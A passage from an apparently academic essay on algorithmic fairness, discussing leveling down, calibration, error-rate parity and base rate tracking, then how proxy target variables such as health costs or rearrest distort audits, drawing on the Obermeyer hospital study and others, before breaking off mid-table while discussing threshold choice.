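Another objection to these criteria concerns the effects of enforcing them. Robert Long, who favors calibration, argues against equal false positive rates partly on this ground. Fleisher gives the example of COMPAS, whose false positive rates Northpointe could equalize by giving every white defendant a higher score. More white defendants would wrongly go to jail, and Black defendants would be no better off. Philosophers call this leveling down, after an objection that Derek Parfit raised against valuing equality for its own sake.

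In *Algorithmic Indirect Discrimination, Fairness and Harm*, Thomsen extends the objection to three kinds of parity, using the example of a hospital that tests tumors. Malignant tumors are fatal if untreated, but the treatment has very bad side effects.

In the first case, tumors are malignant in 50% of majority patients and 20% of minority patients, and the test is perfect. The hospital could diagnose malignancy at the same rate in both groups only by misdiagnosing people. In the second, the test is right for 99% of majority patients and 95% of minority patients, and nobody can improve it for the minority. Equal accuracy would require more wrong diagnoses in the majority. In the third, missed tumors kill majority patients but not minority patients, and the test produces more false alarms per missed tumor for the majority. Equalizing that ratio by missing more tumors in the majority would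 kill patients without helping anyone.

Thomsen argues that if a lack of parity were bad in itself, removing it would be an improvement in at least one respect. He sees no improvement of any kind when parity comes from leveling down, which makes one group worse off without helping the other. Some egalitarians accept that leveling down does make things better in one respect, because the result is more equal. Thomsen answers that they care about how well people's whole lives go, which a diagnosis rate measures poorly. The parity conditions also give the same weight to worsening predictions for a privileged majority as for a disadvantaged minority, which few egalitarians would accept.

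The objection is strong against parity as a goal in itself, but it does not apply to every way of equalizing error rates. The randomizing method spared some harmless people in group A from jail and wrongly jailed more in group B. Because it helped one group and harmed the other, it needs a different assessment.

Thomsen proposes assessing such trades by the harm they do. In the hospital, any wrong diagnosis harms the patient. In a parole system, a high-risk label harms the prisoner even when it is accurate, so prisoners care more about which mistakes the system makes than about how many. Thomsen counts a classification as a harm only if the designers could have avoided it.

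University admissions are a hard case for this account. If there are 100 places, retraining the system changes who is rejected but not how many. Counting harms would then give no reason to object if every place went to the majority. Thomsen answers that some people and groups are more vulnerable than others, so the same rejection can harm them more. Group differences then matter to the assessment again, but as differences in the size of the harm instead of the error rate. Long similarly holds, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, that fairness requires valuing the risk and harm of mistakes equally across groups, and that a decision maker should use different thresholds if a mistake harms one group more.

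### The ratio of mistakes and equal care

Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, rejects calibration, the criterion that Hedden keeps. A calibrated score helps a judge decide what to believe about a defendant, but she argues that fairness usually concerns what people do. Hedden can reply that some beliefs wrong people even if nobody acts on them, such as the assumption that a Black guest at a club must work there.

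Hellman prefers to look at the ratio of false positives to false negatives. A court that sets a threshold is deciding how many harmless people it will jail to avoid releasing one dangerous person, and it should use the same number for everyone. In ProPublica's data, the ratio is 1.5 among Black defendants and 0.76 among white defendants.

She treats such a gap as grounds for suspicion but does not call it unfair, because the ratio also depends on base rates. The running example supports her caution. In group A the system makes 100 mistakes of each kind, so the ratio is 1. In group B it makes 40 false positives and 160 false negatives, so the ratio is 0.25. Yet both groups face the same threshold, and the system weighs the two kinds of mistake identically in each. The ratios can differ even when base rates are equal, as in Hedden's rooms, where they are 3 and 1.

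According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Babic and Johnson King hold that fairness requires the decision maker to care equally about each group, and that a difference in the ratio of mistakes is prima facie evidence of a failure to do so. Equal care is an attractive ideal, but trying to equalize the ratio can work against it. To raise the ratio in B to 1, the system would have to flag 120 people in B who score 0.2, while flagging nobody with that score in A. It would then make 136 mistakes of each kind in B, or 272 in total instead of 200. If a flag means jail, a person in B who scores 0.2 could fairly say that the court cares less about people like her.

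A more direct check is to compare the least risky person the system flags in each group. Corbett-Davies and Goel favor this comparison because it depends on how the decision maker treats close calls, not on how many clear cases each group has. Hedden points out a practical difficulty with it, which is that people must first agree on which features should count, or they will disagree about who is a close call.

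### Objections to calibration, and base rate tracking

The coin example did not count against calibration, but that does not make calibration necessary or sufficient for fairness. The redlining example already showed that a bank can discriminate with calibrated scores. Fleisher describes several uncalibrated systems that seem fair. In one case, a city must decide which houses to clear of lead paint. A child could be poisoned if the city misses a house, and treating a house is cheap, so the system gives every house the maximum score of 10. Black homeowners are more likely to have lead paint, so a 10 corresponds to a higher risk for them than for white homeowners. The scores are therefore not calibrated, but no homeowner has grounds for complaint.

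Hedden has a good answer to this case, because a score of 10 given to every house is an instruction, not an estimate. The city could keep calibrated estimates of lead risk and set the threshold at zero. A second case is harder for him. A college deliberately gives Black applicants higher scores than their chances of graduating would justify, to redress past injustice. Fleisher considers this fair but acknowledges that affirmative action is controversial. Hedden could again recommend leaving the scores unadjusted and using different thresholds. He allows that changing a fair predictor may be right if the law or politics rules out different thresholds, but he would not say that fairness to individuals requires it.

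Benjamin Eva objects that calibration can fail between subgroups without any bias between the groups that matter. He imagines car insurance applicants sorted by both age and credit record. A score might not be calibrated across all four combinations and still treat young and old drivers fairly. (Lily Hu presses the related point that everyone belongs to many groups at once.)

Eva's own criterion is base rate tracking, the condition that Stewart and colleagues used in place of calibration. It requires the gap between groups' average scores to match the gap between their base rates, so that the scores do not make one group look worse, relative to another, than it is. Suppose 10% of borrowers default in one neighborhood and 20% in another, and a bank gives every borrower in the first a score of 0.1 and every borrower in the second a score of 0.6. Suppose also that 80% of one group live in the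 first neighborhood and 80% of the other group live in the second. If default rates within each neighborhood are the same for both groups, each score corresponds to the same default rate in either group. The groups' base rates are 12% and 18%, a gap of 6 percentage points, but their average scores are 0.2 and 0.5, a gap of 30 points. The scores violate base rate tracking because they exaggerate the difference fivefold.

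Calibration in the full sense would also detect this, since the second neighborhood's score should be 0.2. Base rate tracking is useful mainly for scores that are not meant to be probabilities. It cannot detect redlining by a bank that uses accurate scores, and Eva does not offer it as a complete test.

Base rate tracking also has counterexamples as a requirement of fairness. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of airports, which screen everybody's bags although some passengers pose more risk than others. Most people regard this as a model of fairness. Fleisher cites a case from Grant in which a lender overestimates the risk of some Black applicants, but only those so safe that they all get loans anyway. The scores are inaccurate, but nobody is worse off. Someone who thinks that a false belief can itself wrong a person might still object to the scores. Stewart and colleagues proved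 that base rate tracking also conflicts with balance when base rates differ, so adopting it would not avoid the impossibility theorems.

### Letting the purpose select the criterion

Perhaps different decisions call for different criteria. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2023), in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, give a rule for choosing. Let U be the benefit or harm a person receives, and J whatever morally justifies giving some people more than others, such as need or merit. A procedure is fair only if, for every value j,

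E(U | J = j, G = A) = E(U | J = j, G = B)

In words, equally deserving people should have the same prospects on average, whichever group they belong to. G covers only groups that matter socially, such as races, so a procedure that happens to favor people born on odd-numbered days can still be fair.

The rule yields different criteria depending on what U and J are. Suppose a city gives cash to families to keep children in school. The benefit is the cash, which goes to the families the system flags, so U is F. The justification is that the child would otherwise drop out, so J is Y. The rule then requires equal error rates. Now suppose a company lets amateurs drive a Formula 1 car if it predicts that they can do so safely. The harm or benefit is what happens on the track, so U is Y. Loi and colleagues treat the company's decision as the justification for the difference in outcomes, so J is F.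 The rule then requires equal predictive values, which means that the drivers the company clears should be equally safe in each group.

They test the rule on a grading example adapted from Long. An algorithm grades 303 papers by Buddhist students and 303 by Muslim students. In each group, a third of its A's and a third of its B's are wrong.

| | Buddhist students | Muslim students |
|---|---|---|
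| Received an A | 3 of 303 | 300 of 303 |
| Wrote an A paper and received an A | 2 of 102 | 200 of 201 |
| Wrote a B paper and received an A | 1 of 201 | 100 of 102 |

The predictive values are equal, but a Buddhist student who writes an A paper has almost no chance of getting an A. The quality of the paper justifies the grade, so the rule requires equal error rates, which the algorithm is far from meeting. Loi and colleagues would reach the same conclusion even if the cause were innocent, for example if the algorithm misjudged younger students' work and one religious group were younger.

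Applied to COMPAS, the rule shows that the two sides disagree about J, which is what justifies detention. The harm is detention, so U is F. If the fact that a person will reoffend justifies detention, J is Y and ProPublica's comparison is the right one. If the risk a person poses on the day of the hearing justifies it, J is that risk. A single threshold on accurate scores then treats equally risky people identically, and unequal error rates are no objection. Courts cannot know who will reoffend, which favors the second answer. The first remains appealing because defendants who would not have reoffended lose their freedom either way.

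Loi and colleagues concede that their rule selects one of these two criteria only in special cases. Often a decision and its outcome both affect people's welfare, and then neither criterion captures fairness. The rule is also awkward in the school example, because if Black children drop out more often, equal error rates mean that the white children who receive cash are, on average, less likely to need it than the Black children who do.

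Another objection is that equal error rates do not give individuals equal prospects. Sune Holm defended equal error rates using John Broome's theory that fairness means satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. On this view, if two patients have equal claims to one kidney, the fair substitute is a lottery with equal chances. Castro, in *Broomean(ish) Algorithmic Fairness?*, objects that a group's error rate is not any member's chance of an error. In group A, the false negative rate is 20%, but the system always misses the people with the trait who score 0.2 and never misses those who score 0.8, so nobody faces a 20% chance of being missed. Castro adds that equal rates do not help when claims differ in strength, as when some people need therapy much more than others.

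His alternative is to test whether a person's prediction would have been different if the person had belonged to another group. Hedden's system passes this test because moving someone to the other room does not change their coin. Applying the test to race requires a model of how race has affected the person's grades, income or arrest record, which is much harder to agree on than a table of error rates. Loi and colleagues defend the use of group averages on other grounds. They consider it unfair for courts to convict 30% of innocent Black men and 20% of innocent white men, even if race did not cause the difference and no individual's chance of conviction was exactly 30%.

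### Criteria as evidence

Since every criterion seems to have counterexamples, Fleisher proposes treating the criteria as evidence of fairness or unfairness rather than as definitions of fairness. Fingerprints on a weapon are similarly useful as evidence of murder, even though a murderer can wear gloves and an innocent person's prints can be on the weapon.

An auditor following this approach first asks what fairness requires in the case at hand and what is known about the people involved. She uses this to work out what results a fair system would produce, then compares them with the actual results. For a credit score that consumers use to judge whether they can afford a loan, she would expect calibration. If the groups repay at different rates, the theorems imply that she should also expect unequal false positive rates, so finding them would not be evidence for or against bias. On this account,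 incompatible criteria are no more troubling than conflicting pieces of evidence.

Fleisher's account also explains why leveling down does not help. Raising white defendants' scores until the false positive rates match removes the evidence of the problem but leaves the problem in place. On this account, a change is worthwhile only if it acts on the cause of the disparity.

The account is less helpful about how strong the evidence is. A result supports a charge of unfairness only to the extent that an unfair system is more likely than a fair one to produce it. When base rates differ, calibrated scores with imperfect predictions produce unequal error rates or unequal averages whether or not anyone has acted unfairly. Fleisher accepts this for the credit score, but judges that COMPAS's false positive rates are stronger evidence than its calibration. His reason is that people COMPAS wrongly flags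 may go to jail unnecessarily, and he thinks who bears this harm matters much more than whether a score carries the same information for each group. That is a reason to care about the gap in false positive rates, but it does not show that an unfair tool is more likely than a fair one to produce it. Fleisher also argues that injustice explains why base rates differ, and that in a just society a fair score could meet both criteria. This makes the gap evidence about policing and poverty more than about the tool. Fleisher can accept that, since his account also covers the wider social system, but Northpointe could accept it too.

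### Looking beyond the algorithm

Others think this whole debate has the wrong focus. In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, Green (2022) calls the usual approach formal algorithmic fairness, because it examines whether similar people receive similar treatment in a single decision. A college that judges every applicant by the same grades and test scores passes this test, even if racial inequality in schooling has shaped those grades. Green draws on legal and philosophical theories of substantive equality, which aim to end social hierarchies, and recommends two kinds of reform, one to reduce the inequalities that people bring to the decision and the other to reduce the harm to those it goes against.

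Green presents this as an escape from the impossibility results. The first kind of reform can provide a mathematical escape, because the theorems no longer apply once base rates are equal. The second leaves the arithmetic unchanged but makes the scores less consequential. If a high risk score led to a text message reminder about a court date instead of jail, a gap in false positive rates would matter far less. Defenders of the criteria can agree with this and point out that a judge still has to rule on tomorrow's defendants before any reform can change their base rates. Hedden even recommends similar remedies. He compares the problem to a congestion charge that burdens poor drivers, where a city may do better to keep the charge and cut poor people's taxes than to redesign the charge. He and Green disagree about whether to call the predictor fair in the meantime.

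In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) argues that fairness belongs to a whole decision system, including the officials who use the scores, the procedures for appeal and the society around them. He therefore considers it a category error to ask whether the algorithm alone is fair, like asking what color a number is. He gives the example of a version of COMPAS with no racial disparity. Courts using it would still jail people for crimes they are only predicted to commit, and many people would still call that unjust.

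Narayanan has evidence that statistics about an algorithm can be a poor guide to its effects in practice. When Kentucky introduced risk scores for bail, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants. Megan Stevenson traced this to differences between judges, which an audit of the scores could not have found. Judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail practices more than judges in racially mixed urban areas, while Black and white defendants within the same county saw similar gains.

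Hiring software shows the opposite failure, in which a tool passes a bias audit but is still objectionable. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of no vendor that has allowed an independent test of whether its product predicts job performance. Journalists found that one video interview tool gave the same applicant a much higher score after they digitally added a bookshelf to the background. A tool that scored applicants at random would satisfy the criteria of equal selection rates and equal error rates, but applicants would still have to go through its interviews.

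In his view the criteria are at best diagnostics that can alert people to discrimination, and designers should never treat them as constraints to satisfy. He thinks democratic politics should decide how much inequality a company or a court must correct. He gives the example of Amazon, which in 2016 chose neighborhoods for free same-day delivery based on cost. Black residents were less than half as likely as white residents to live in a neighborhood that qualified, and no formula can determine how much of the country's history Amazon should make up for.

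Defenders can accept most of this and still evaluate algorithms. Narayanan himself lists cases in which public scrutiny of a biased system led to a remedy, including a résumé screener that Amazon abandoned because of gender bias. Some faults are also in the score itself. COMPAS, for example, overstates women's risk. A calibration check detects this fault, and the company can correct it without changes to the rest of the court system.

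## Choosing what the score predicts

Corbett-Davies and Goel compared COMPAS scores with recorded outcomes and found that the scores overstate women's risk. Checks for equal error rates, balance and calibration also compare scores with recorded outcomes, treating this target variable as the truth. If the target variable is a poor measure of what the users care about, a system can pass such a check and still treat a group badly.

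### From a vague aim to a target variable

A company that wants "good" employees has no record of who is good, so it has to predict an outcome it already measures instead. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) describes an employer who wants personable sales staff and settles for predicting sales figures. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) gives the example of an employer who counts employees as good if they are rarely late. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average and live further from work, this target puts them at a disadvantage even when they do the job better. Even an outcome that seems fixed, such as loan default, involves a choice, because the lender must first decide how many months of missed payments count as default (Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues, 2023, *Multi-Target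 Multiplicity*).

Passi and Barocas drew on six months of fieldwork with a corporate data science team, including a project on car loans. They found that the people involved keep renegotiating what the problem is, partly to suit the data they have, and rarely consider moral questions explicitly as they do so.

Choosing to predict an outcome that is more common in one group, such as lateness, can create a disparity. An employer may choose such a target in good faith, overlook another that would serve the business equally well with less disparity, or choose it deliberately because it correlates with race. Some outcomes are also harder to predict for one group from the available features, so the score makes more errors for that group.

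Worst of all, the records may measure the outcome less accurately for one group. Designers usually test a system on records with the same errors as the records they built it from, so the tests do not reveal the problem. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a British medical school that built a program in the 1980s to sort applications, using the staff's earlier admission decisions as examples. The staff had discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background, and the program reproduced their bias, so it performed well when measured against those decisions.

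### When the records miss more people in one group

Two new hypothetical groups, C and D, each have 1,000 people, of whom 400 need extra care. The designers cannot observe need directly, so they use a recorded diagnosis as a proxy target. Doctors have diagnosed 90% of the people who need care in C but only 60% in D. The recorded base rates are therefore 36% and 24%, although the true rate is 40% in both groups.

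The example assumes that nobody gets a diagnosis without needing care, and that among people who need care, the chance of a diagnosis depends only on their group.

Suppose a score is calibrated to the records in both groups. Among people in C who score 0.3, 30% have a diagnosis, so 0.3/0.9, or 33%, need care. Among people in D with the same score, 0.3/0.6, or 50%, need care. Checking calibration against the records would not reveal this difference.

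The effect on decisions can be drastic. Suppose that 600 people in each group have mild symptoms and 400 have severe ones, and that 200 people in each of these sets need care. A system that uses group membership and fits the records perfectly gives these scores:

| | Need care, both groups | Score in C | Score in D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild symptoms | 33% | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Severe symptoms | 50% | 0.45 | 0.30 |

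With a threshold of 0.4, everyone with severe symptoms in C gets care and nobody in D does. The groups have identical needs and symptoms, and the entire difference comes from diagnoses that doctors missed.

A system that leaves out group membership does better here. It scores people with mild symptoms at 0.25 and people with severe symptoms at 0.375, whichever group they belong to. A threshold of 0.35 then selects the 400 people with severe symptoms in each group. An auditor who has only the records would nevertheless find fault with it:

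| | C, from the records | D, from the records | True value in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 34% | 37% | 33% |
| Positive predictive value | 45% | 30% | 50% |

The auditor would conclude that flags are much less reliable in D and that the scores are not calibrated within groups. Adding group membership would fix the calibration but bring back the system that gives D nothing. The false negative rate is correct only because the diagnosed people are a representative sample of those in need. If doctors in D mostly missed people with mild symptoms, the rate would be wrong too.

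The system meets every criterion in the table at once when judged against real need, because the gap between the recorded base rates comes entirely from measurement.

### Health costs as a stand-in for health

The best-known real case is a commercial algorithm that helps American hospitals choose patients for care management programs, which provide dedicated nurses and extra appointments to people with complex needs. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). By industry estimates, US health systems apply tools of this kind to about 200 million people a year.

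The researchers obtained the scores, inputs and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for enrollment if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs the following year. Its cost predictions were close to calibrated. At the median score, Black patients had costs of $5,147 and white patients had costs of $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

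But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that, at a given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia.

Costs were a misleading target because the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Less of the money went to surgery and specialists, and more went to emergency visits and dialysis. All the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other explanations, such as poor transportation, the demands of jobs and child care, distrust of the health system and discrimination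 by doctors.

Comparing selection rates would not have revealed the problem either. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile, so the algorithm selected them at about 1.6 times the rate of white patients. They were also sicker on average, with 1.9 active chronic conditions compared with 1.2 for white patients, and selecting by need would have included even more of them.

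To estimate how many more, the researchers simulated replacing the healthiest white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from below it, until the next two patients to be swapped were equally ill. The Black share of patients above the cut-off rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This widely quoted figure is probably higher than any real algorithm could justify. The simulation used patients' actual health in the year that the score covers, which nobody knows in advance. It also gave places only to Black patients, although some white patients below the cut-off may have been just as sick.

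In a more realistic experiment, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same features, again without race, and changed only the target variable. One model predicted total costs, another avoidable costs (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third the number of active chronic conditions. The table covers the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Target variable | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients |
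|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Obermeyer and colleagues slightly overstate how similarly the models perform, since the patients chosen by the chronic conditions model account for about a quarter less of total costs than those chosen by the cost model. But the share of Black patients among those chosen is nearly twice as high with the chronic conditions model.

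Doctors could correct the scores but did so only slightly. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing randomly among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions would have made it 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the result, finding that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined health with costs, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They kept the same features and training method and added no fairness constraint.

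Later work has treated this as a general problem. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) cites other systems with mismatched targets, including one that contributed to the unjustified firing of teachers and others that worried social workers who investigate child abuse. The paper also reviews experiments on how people use predictive models to make decisions, and finds that few examine whether the model predicts the right thing.

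### How far the choice of target changes who is selected

In the hospital study, one target was plainly worse than another. Watson-Daniels and colleagues examine cases where several targets are defensible, which they call multi-target multiplicity. Agencies often combine such targets. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a tool that ranks homeless people for housing services adds up three predictions: whether a person will need inpatient mental health care, go to jail, or visit an emergency room at least four times within a year. Weighting the three differently would change who ranks highest.

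Suppose a hospital gives a weight of w to predicted cost and 1 − w to predicted illness, after putting both on a common scale. One patient scores 2 for cost and 1 for illness, and another scores 1 for cost and 1.5 for illness. Their combined scores are 1 + w and 1.5 − 0.5w, so the costlier patient ranks above the sicker one only if w is more than a third.

Watson-Daniels and colleagues built an optimization program that finds the best and worst rank each person can get under any weighting of the possible targets. They applied it to an artificial version of the hospital data, which Obermeyer and colleagues released because they could not publish real medical records. For nearly 5% of patients, the decision depended on the weights given to total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions. When the researchers kept one target and switched between models that predicted it almost equally well,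 the share of patients whose decision depended on the choice of model never rose much above 2%.

The choice of target also changed the racial makeup of the selected group. Among models trained on a single target, the Black share of the top 3% varied by more than 10 percentage points, while the selected patients' share of any given outcome varied by less than 5 points. The weighting that produced the highest Black share put 95% on chronic conditions and 5% on total costs, so it was almost the same as predicting chronic conditions alone.

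Some decisions do not depend on the weights. When the program selected the top 10% of patients, more than half of them remained selected under every weighting. Watson-Daniels and colleagues argue that such decisions are easier to defend, because no reasonable alternative would have changed them. Patients whose selection does depend on the weights can ask why the hospital chose those weights. The hospital may have chosen them to exclude a group, since the same program can find the weights that select the fewest members of that group.

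### Rearrest as a stand-in for reoffending

Obermeyer and colleagues could compare costs with laboratory results, but courts have no comparable check on arrests because nobody records crimes that the police never discover. Passi and Barocas describe arrests as a racially biased measure of crime. The police also arrest some people for things they did not do.

The two sides of the COMPAS dispute depend on the arrest records to very different degrees. Northpointe compares the shares of flagged defendants who were rearrested, which were 63% for black defendants and 59% for white defendants. A small number of undetected reoffenders could reverse that comparison. If everyone rearrested in ProPublica's table had reoffended, and so had 33 of the 349 flagged white defendants with no new arrest, the shares would be equal. With more than 33, a flag would be more reliable for white defendants. After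 Barenstein's correction to the data, it would take roughly 40 to make the shares equal.

ProPublica's comparison is much harder to overturn this way. With nothing else changed, the false positive rate for Black defendants would fall to the white rate of 23.5% only if about 500 of the 805 who were flagged but not rearrested had reoffended without being caught. Accounting for mistaken arrests would raise the rate. If 200 of the rearrested Black defendants were innocent, and COMPAS had flagged them as often as the other rearrested Black defendants, the rate would be 47.6% instead of 44.9%.

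Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, built software that automates calculations like these. The user specifies how the records might be wrong and how many might be affected, and the software computes the largest and smallest gaps between the groups that are consistent with the data. The researchers judged that 69% of 14 benchmark datasets use a proxy target. Across these datasets, comparisons of positive predictive values were the most sensitive to errors in the records, followed by comparisons of error rates. Comparisons of selection rates were the least sensitive, because selection rates are calculated without using outcomes.

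In one test, the researchers used a model trained on census income data to have equal error rates. When they allowed up to 5% of the outcomes to be wrong and up to 5% of the population to be missing, the gap in error rates could reach 100%. This is the worst case, in which the errors fall where they widen the gap most. Assumptions about how the errors arise greatly narrow the range. If recording errors depend only on the true outcome and the group, as with C and D, the false negative rate can be calculated exactly.

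### Two assumptions about what records show

Designers have to make assumptions about records that nobody can check. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) argue in *On the (im)possibility of fairness* that most research on fairness makes such assumptions without stating them. They distinguish the construct space, which contains the qualities a decision should depend on, from the observed space, which contains the available measurements. For example, a college might want to admit applicants with grit but have only a survey in which applicants rate their own perseverance.

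One common assumption is "what you see is what you get," meaning that recorded differences between people are close to the real ones. Another is "we're all equal," meaning that the groups are nearly the same in the construct space, so any large gap in the records is a distortion. Friedler and colleagues also allow a moral reading of "we're all equal," in which the groups may really differ but the decision should treat them as if they did not. For C and D, the gap between the recorded rates of 36% and 24% reflects a real difference in need under the first assumption and a failure to diagnose under the second.

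Friedler and colleagues prove that each assumption supports a different kind of rule. If what you see is what you get, a rule that gives similar decisions to people with similar records also gives similar decisions to people who really are similar. The errors add up, so if the records distort the distance between two people by at most 0.05 and the rule by at most another 0.05, the total distortion is at most 0.1. If we're all equal, giving each group the same distribution of decisions guarantees that the process does not distort the differences between groups much more than the differences within them.

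Equalizing decisions between groups that really differ gives the group with the stronger claims less than it is due, and treating skewed records as accurate makes the decisions skewed too.

*Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction* (2022) points out that the two assumptions contradict each other whenever recorded outcomes differ between groups. Both can still be false, as they were in the hospital study, where Black patients were sicker and the cost records understated the difference. A hospital that trusted the records would have kept the original algorithm, while one that assumed equal need would have equalized selection rates, cutting the Black share of automatic places from 17.7% to about 12%.

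In *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2021) point out that "we're all equal" can mean that groups are born with the same potential or that they have the same abilities now. Unequal schools can turn equal potential into unequal ability before anyone measures it, just as poverty can turn equal health at birth into unequal health at fifty. They use two counterexamples to argue that equal selection rates are not always the right remedy, even when injustice or faulty measurement has caused the differences between groups.

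### Matching the criterion to the flaw in the data

Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, derive a criterion from the way the data went wrong. They start from counterfactual fairness, which resembles Castro's test of whether a prediction would change with the person's group. Nobody can observe the same person in two groups, but Anthis and Veitch prove that in some situations an ordinary group criterion is equivalent to counterfactual fairness:

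| Flaw in the data | Example | Equivalent criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Group affects how outcomes enter the records | Police and prosecutors pursue more of one group's crimes | Equal selection rates |
| Group and outcome affect who is in the data | Sick people and richer people have more laboratory tests | Equal error rates |
| Group and features affect who is in the data | A bank has records only of people whose finances led them to choose it | Calibration |

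C and D illustrate the first row. Group membership affects diagnosis but not symptoms, so a system that uses only symptoms selects the same share of each group.

For the second row, imagine a rich town and a poor town, each with 1,000 people, 200 of whom have a disease. In both towns, a blood marker appears in 80% of sick people and 10% of healthy people. Every sick person gets tested, but only half of the healthy people in the rich town and a quarter of those in the poor town do. The laboratory therefore has data on 200 sick and 400 healthy people from the rich town, and on 200 sick and 200 healthy people from the poor town.

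Flagging everyone with the marker gives a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 20% in both towns. But the selection rates are 33% in the rich town and 45% in the poor one, and the positive predictive values are 80% and 89%. Those gaps come from differences in who got tested, so they are not a reason to change the test.

In the bank's case, people with the same finances repay equally often in both groups, so a score based on finances is calibrated. Selection rates and error rates can still differ widely between the groups because the bank attracts a different mix of people from each.

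Anthis and Veitch tested these results on census income records, to which they added an artificial group and each kind of flaw. When they corrupted the recorded outcomes, an ordinary model was 83% accurate on the corrupted records and the counterfactually fair model was 77% accurate. On the clean records, the ordinary model was 80% accurate and the fair one 82%. A designer who judged the two by accuracy on the available data would have chosen the model that was less accurate on the clean records. When the flaw was in which people the data included, the two models' accuracy on the clean records differed by one percentage point or less.

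The results depend on the strong assumption that the association between group and outcome is "purely spurious," meaning that it comes entirely from the flaw in the data. In the example about crime, race affects whether the authorities pursue an offense but not whether a person commits one. If discrimination has also made one group poorer, and poverty leads some people to crime, the equivalence no longer holds. Designers also need to know which flaw their data has, and many datasets have more than one. Fawkes and colleagues looked for proxy targets, selective data and outcomes influenced by the institution's own policies, and found at least two of these in 92% of their benchmark datasets.

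The counterfactual is also unclear. Anthis and Veitch imagine Bob, a Black defendant whom a court has judged high-risk. A white Bob might have white parents but grow up in the same mostly Black neighborhood, or he might grow up somewhere else, attend different schools and have a different job. Anthis and Veitch leave open which of these Bobs the court should consider.

### Evidence that one target is better than another

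Every target variable in these examples stands in for something else, but some are better than others, and the hospital study is good evidence of this. Blood tests and blood pressure readings, which measure health without relying on billing data, showed that Black patients were sicker than their scores indicated, as did the count of chronic conditions. When several independent measures differ from a proxy target in the same direction, the proxy is probably wrong.

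Knowing what a program does also helps in choosing the target. Care management programs work mainly by preventing medical crises, which favors predicting avoidable costs or chronic illness. The manufacturer had a reasonable case for predicting total costs, since one aim of these programs is to save money and the most expensive patients might offer the largest savings. But Obermeyer and colleagues cite evidence that the programs do not reduce costs overall. Compared with the model that predicted total costs, the one that predicted chronic conditions selected patients with 41% more of those conditions and almost the same share of avoidable costs. A hospital that wants to prevent crises would therefore lose very little by predicting chronic conditions instead.

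The better target is still flawed, because a patient's chronic conditions enter the records only after a doctor diagnoses them. Black patients in the study had 4.3 outpatient visits a year, compared with 4.9 for white patients. If doctors missed more of Black patients' illnesses as a result, the real gap in health was larger than the study found, and a model trained on diagnoses would still underestimate these patients' need.

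An institution can also change the outcome it is trying to predict. Guerdan and colleagues note that enrolling patients in a program can raise their costs while improving their health. Fawkes and colleagues give the example of a bank that both approves loans and sets their interest rates. If the bank charges one group higher rates, more of that group will default, and its records will then seem to justify refusing them loans. The bank can check for this effect by comparing borrowers who had similar finances but paid different rates.

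Evidence helps less when people disagree about the aim. In *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024) describe two kinds of model for deciding who should have a scan for lung cancer. One predicts who will get the disease, and the other predicts how many years of life a scan would add. The second may give Black Americans lower priority, although its target may seem closer to the purpose of screening. Black Americans have shorter lives on average, which researchers attribute to conditions such as income and where people live, so preventing a death adds fewer years. More accurate estimates of life expectancy would not remove this difference. The people who run the program have to decide whether to save as many lives as possible or as many years of life.

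## Choosing the threshold

Once a hospital or a court has chosen what to predict, it must decide how high a score has to be before it acts. The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be, which a score can't measure.

### Weighing the two kinds of mistake

Let c be the cost of flagging someone who lacks the trait and m the cost of missing someone who has it, and suppose for now that correct decisions cost nothing. If a person has a calibrated score of s, flagging that person is a mistake with probability 1 − s, so the expected cost is (1 − s)c. Not flagging is a mistake with probability s, so the expected cost is sm. Flagging is at least as good as not flagging if

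(1 − s)c ≤ sm

Solving for s gives the threshold that minimizes the total cost of mistakes:

t = c/(c + m)

The threshold depends only on how bad a missed case is relative to a false alarm. It is 0.5 if the two are equally bad and 0.1 if a missed case is nine times as bad.

Everyone in groups A and B scores either 0.8 or 0.2, so a threshold can produce only three policies:

| | Missed case more than 4 times as bad | Costs closer together | False alarm more than 4 times as bad |
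|---|---|---|---|
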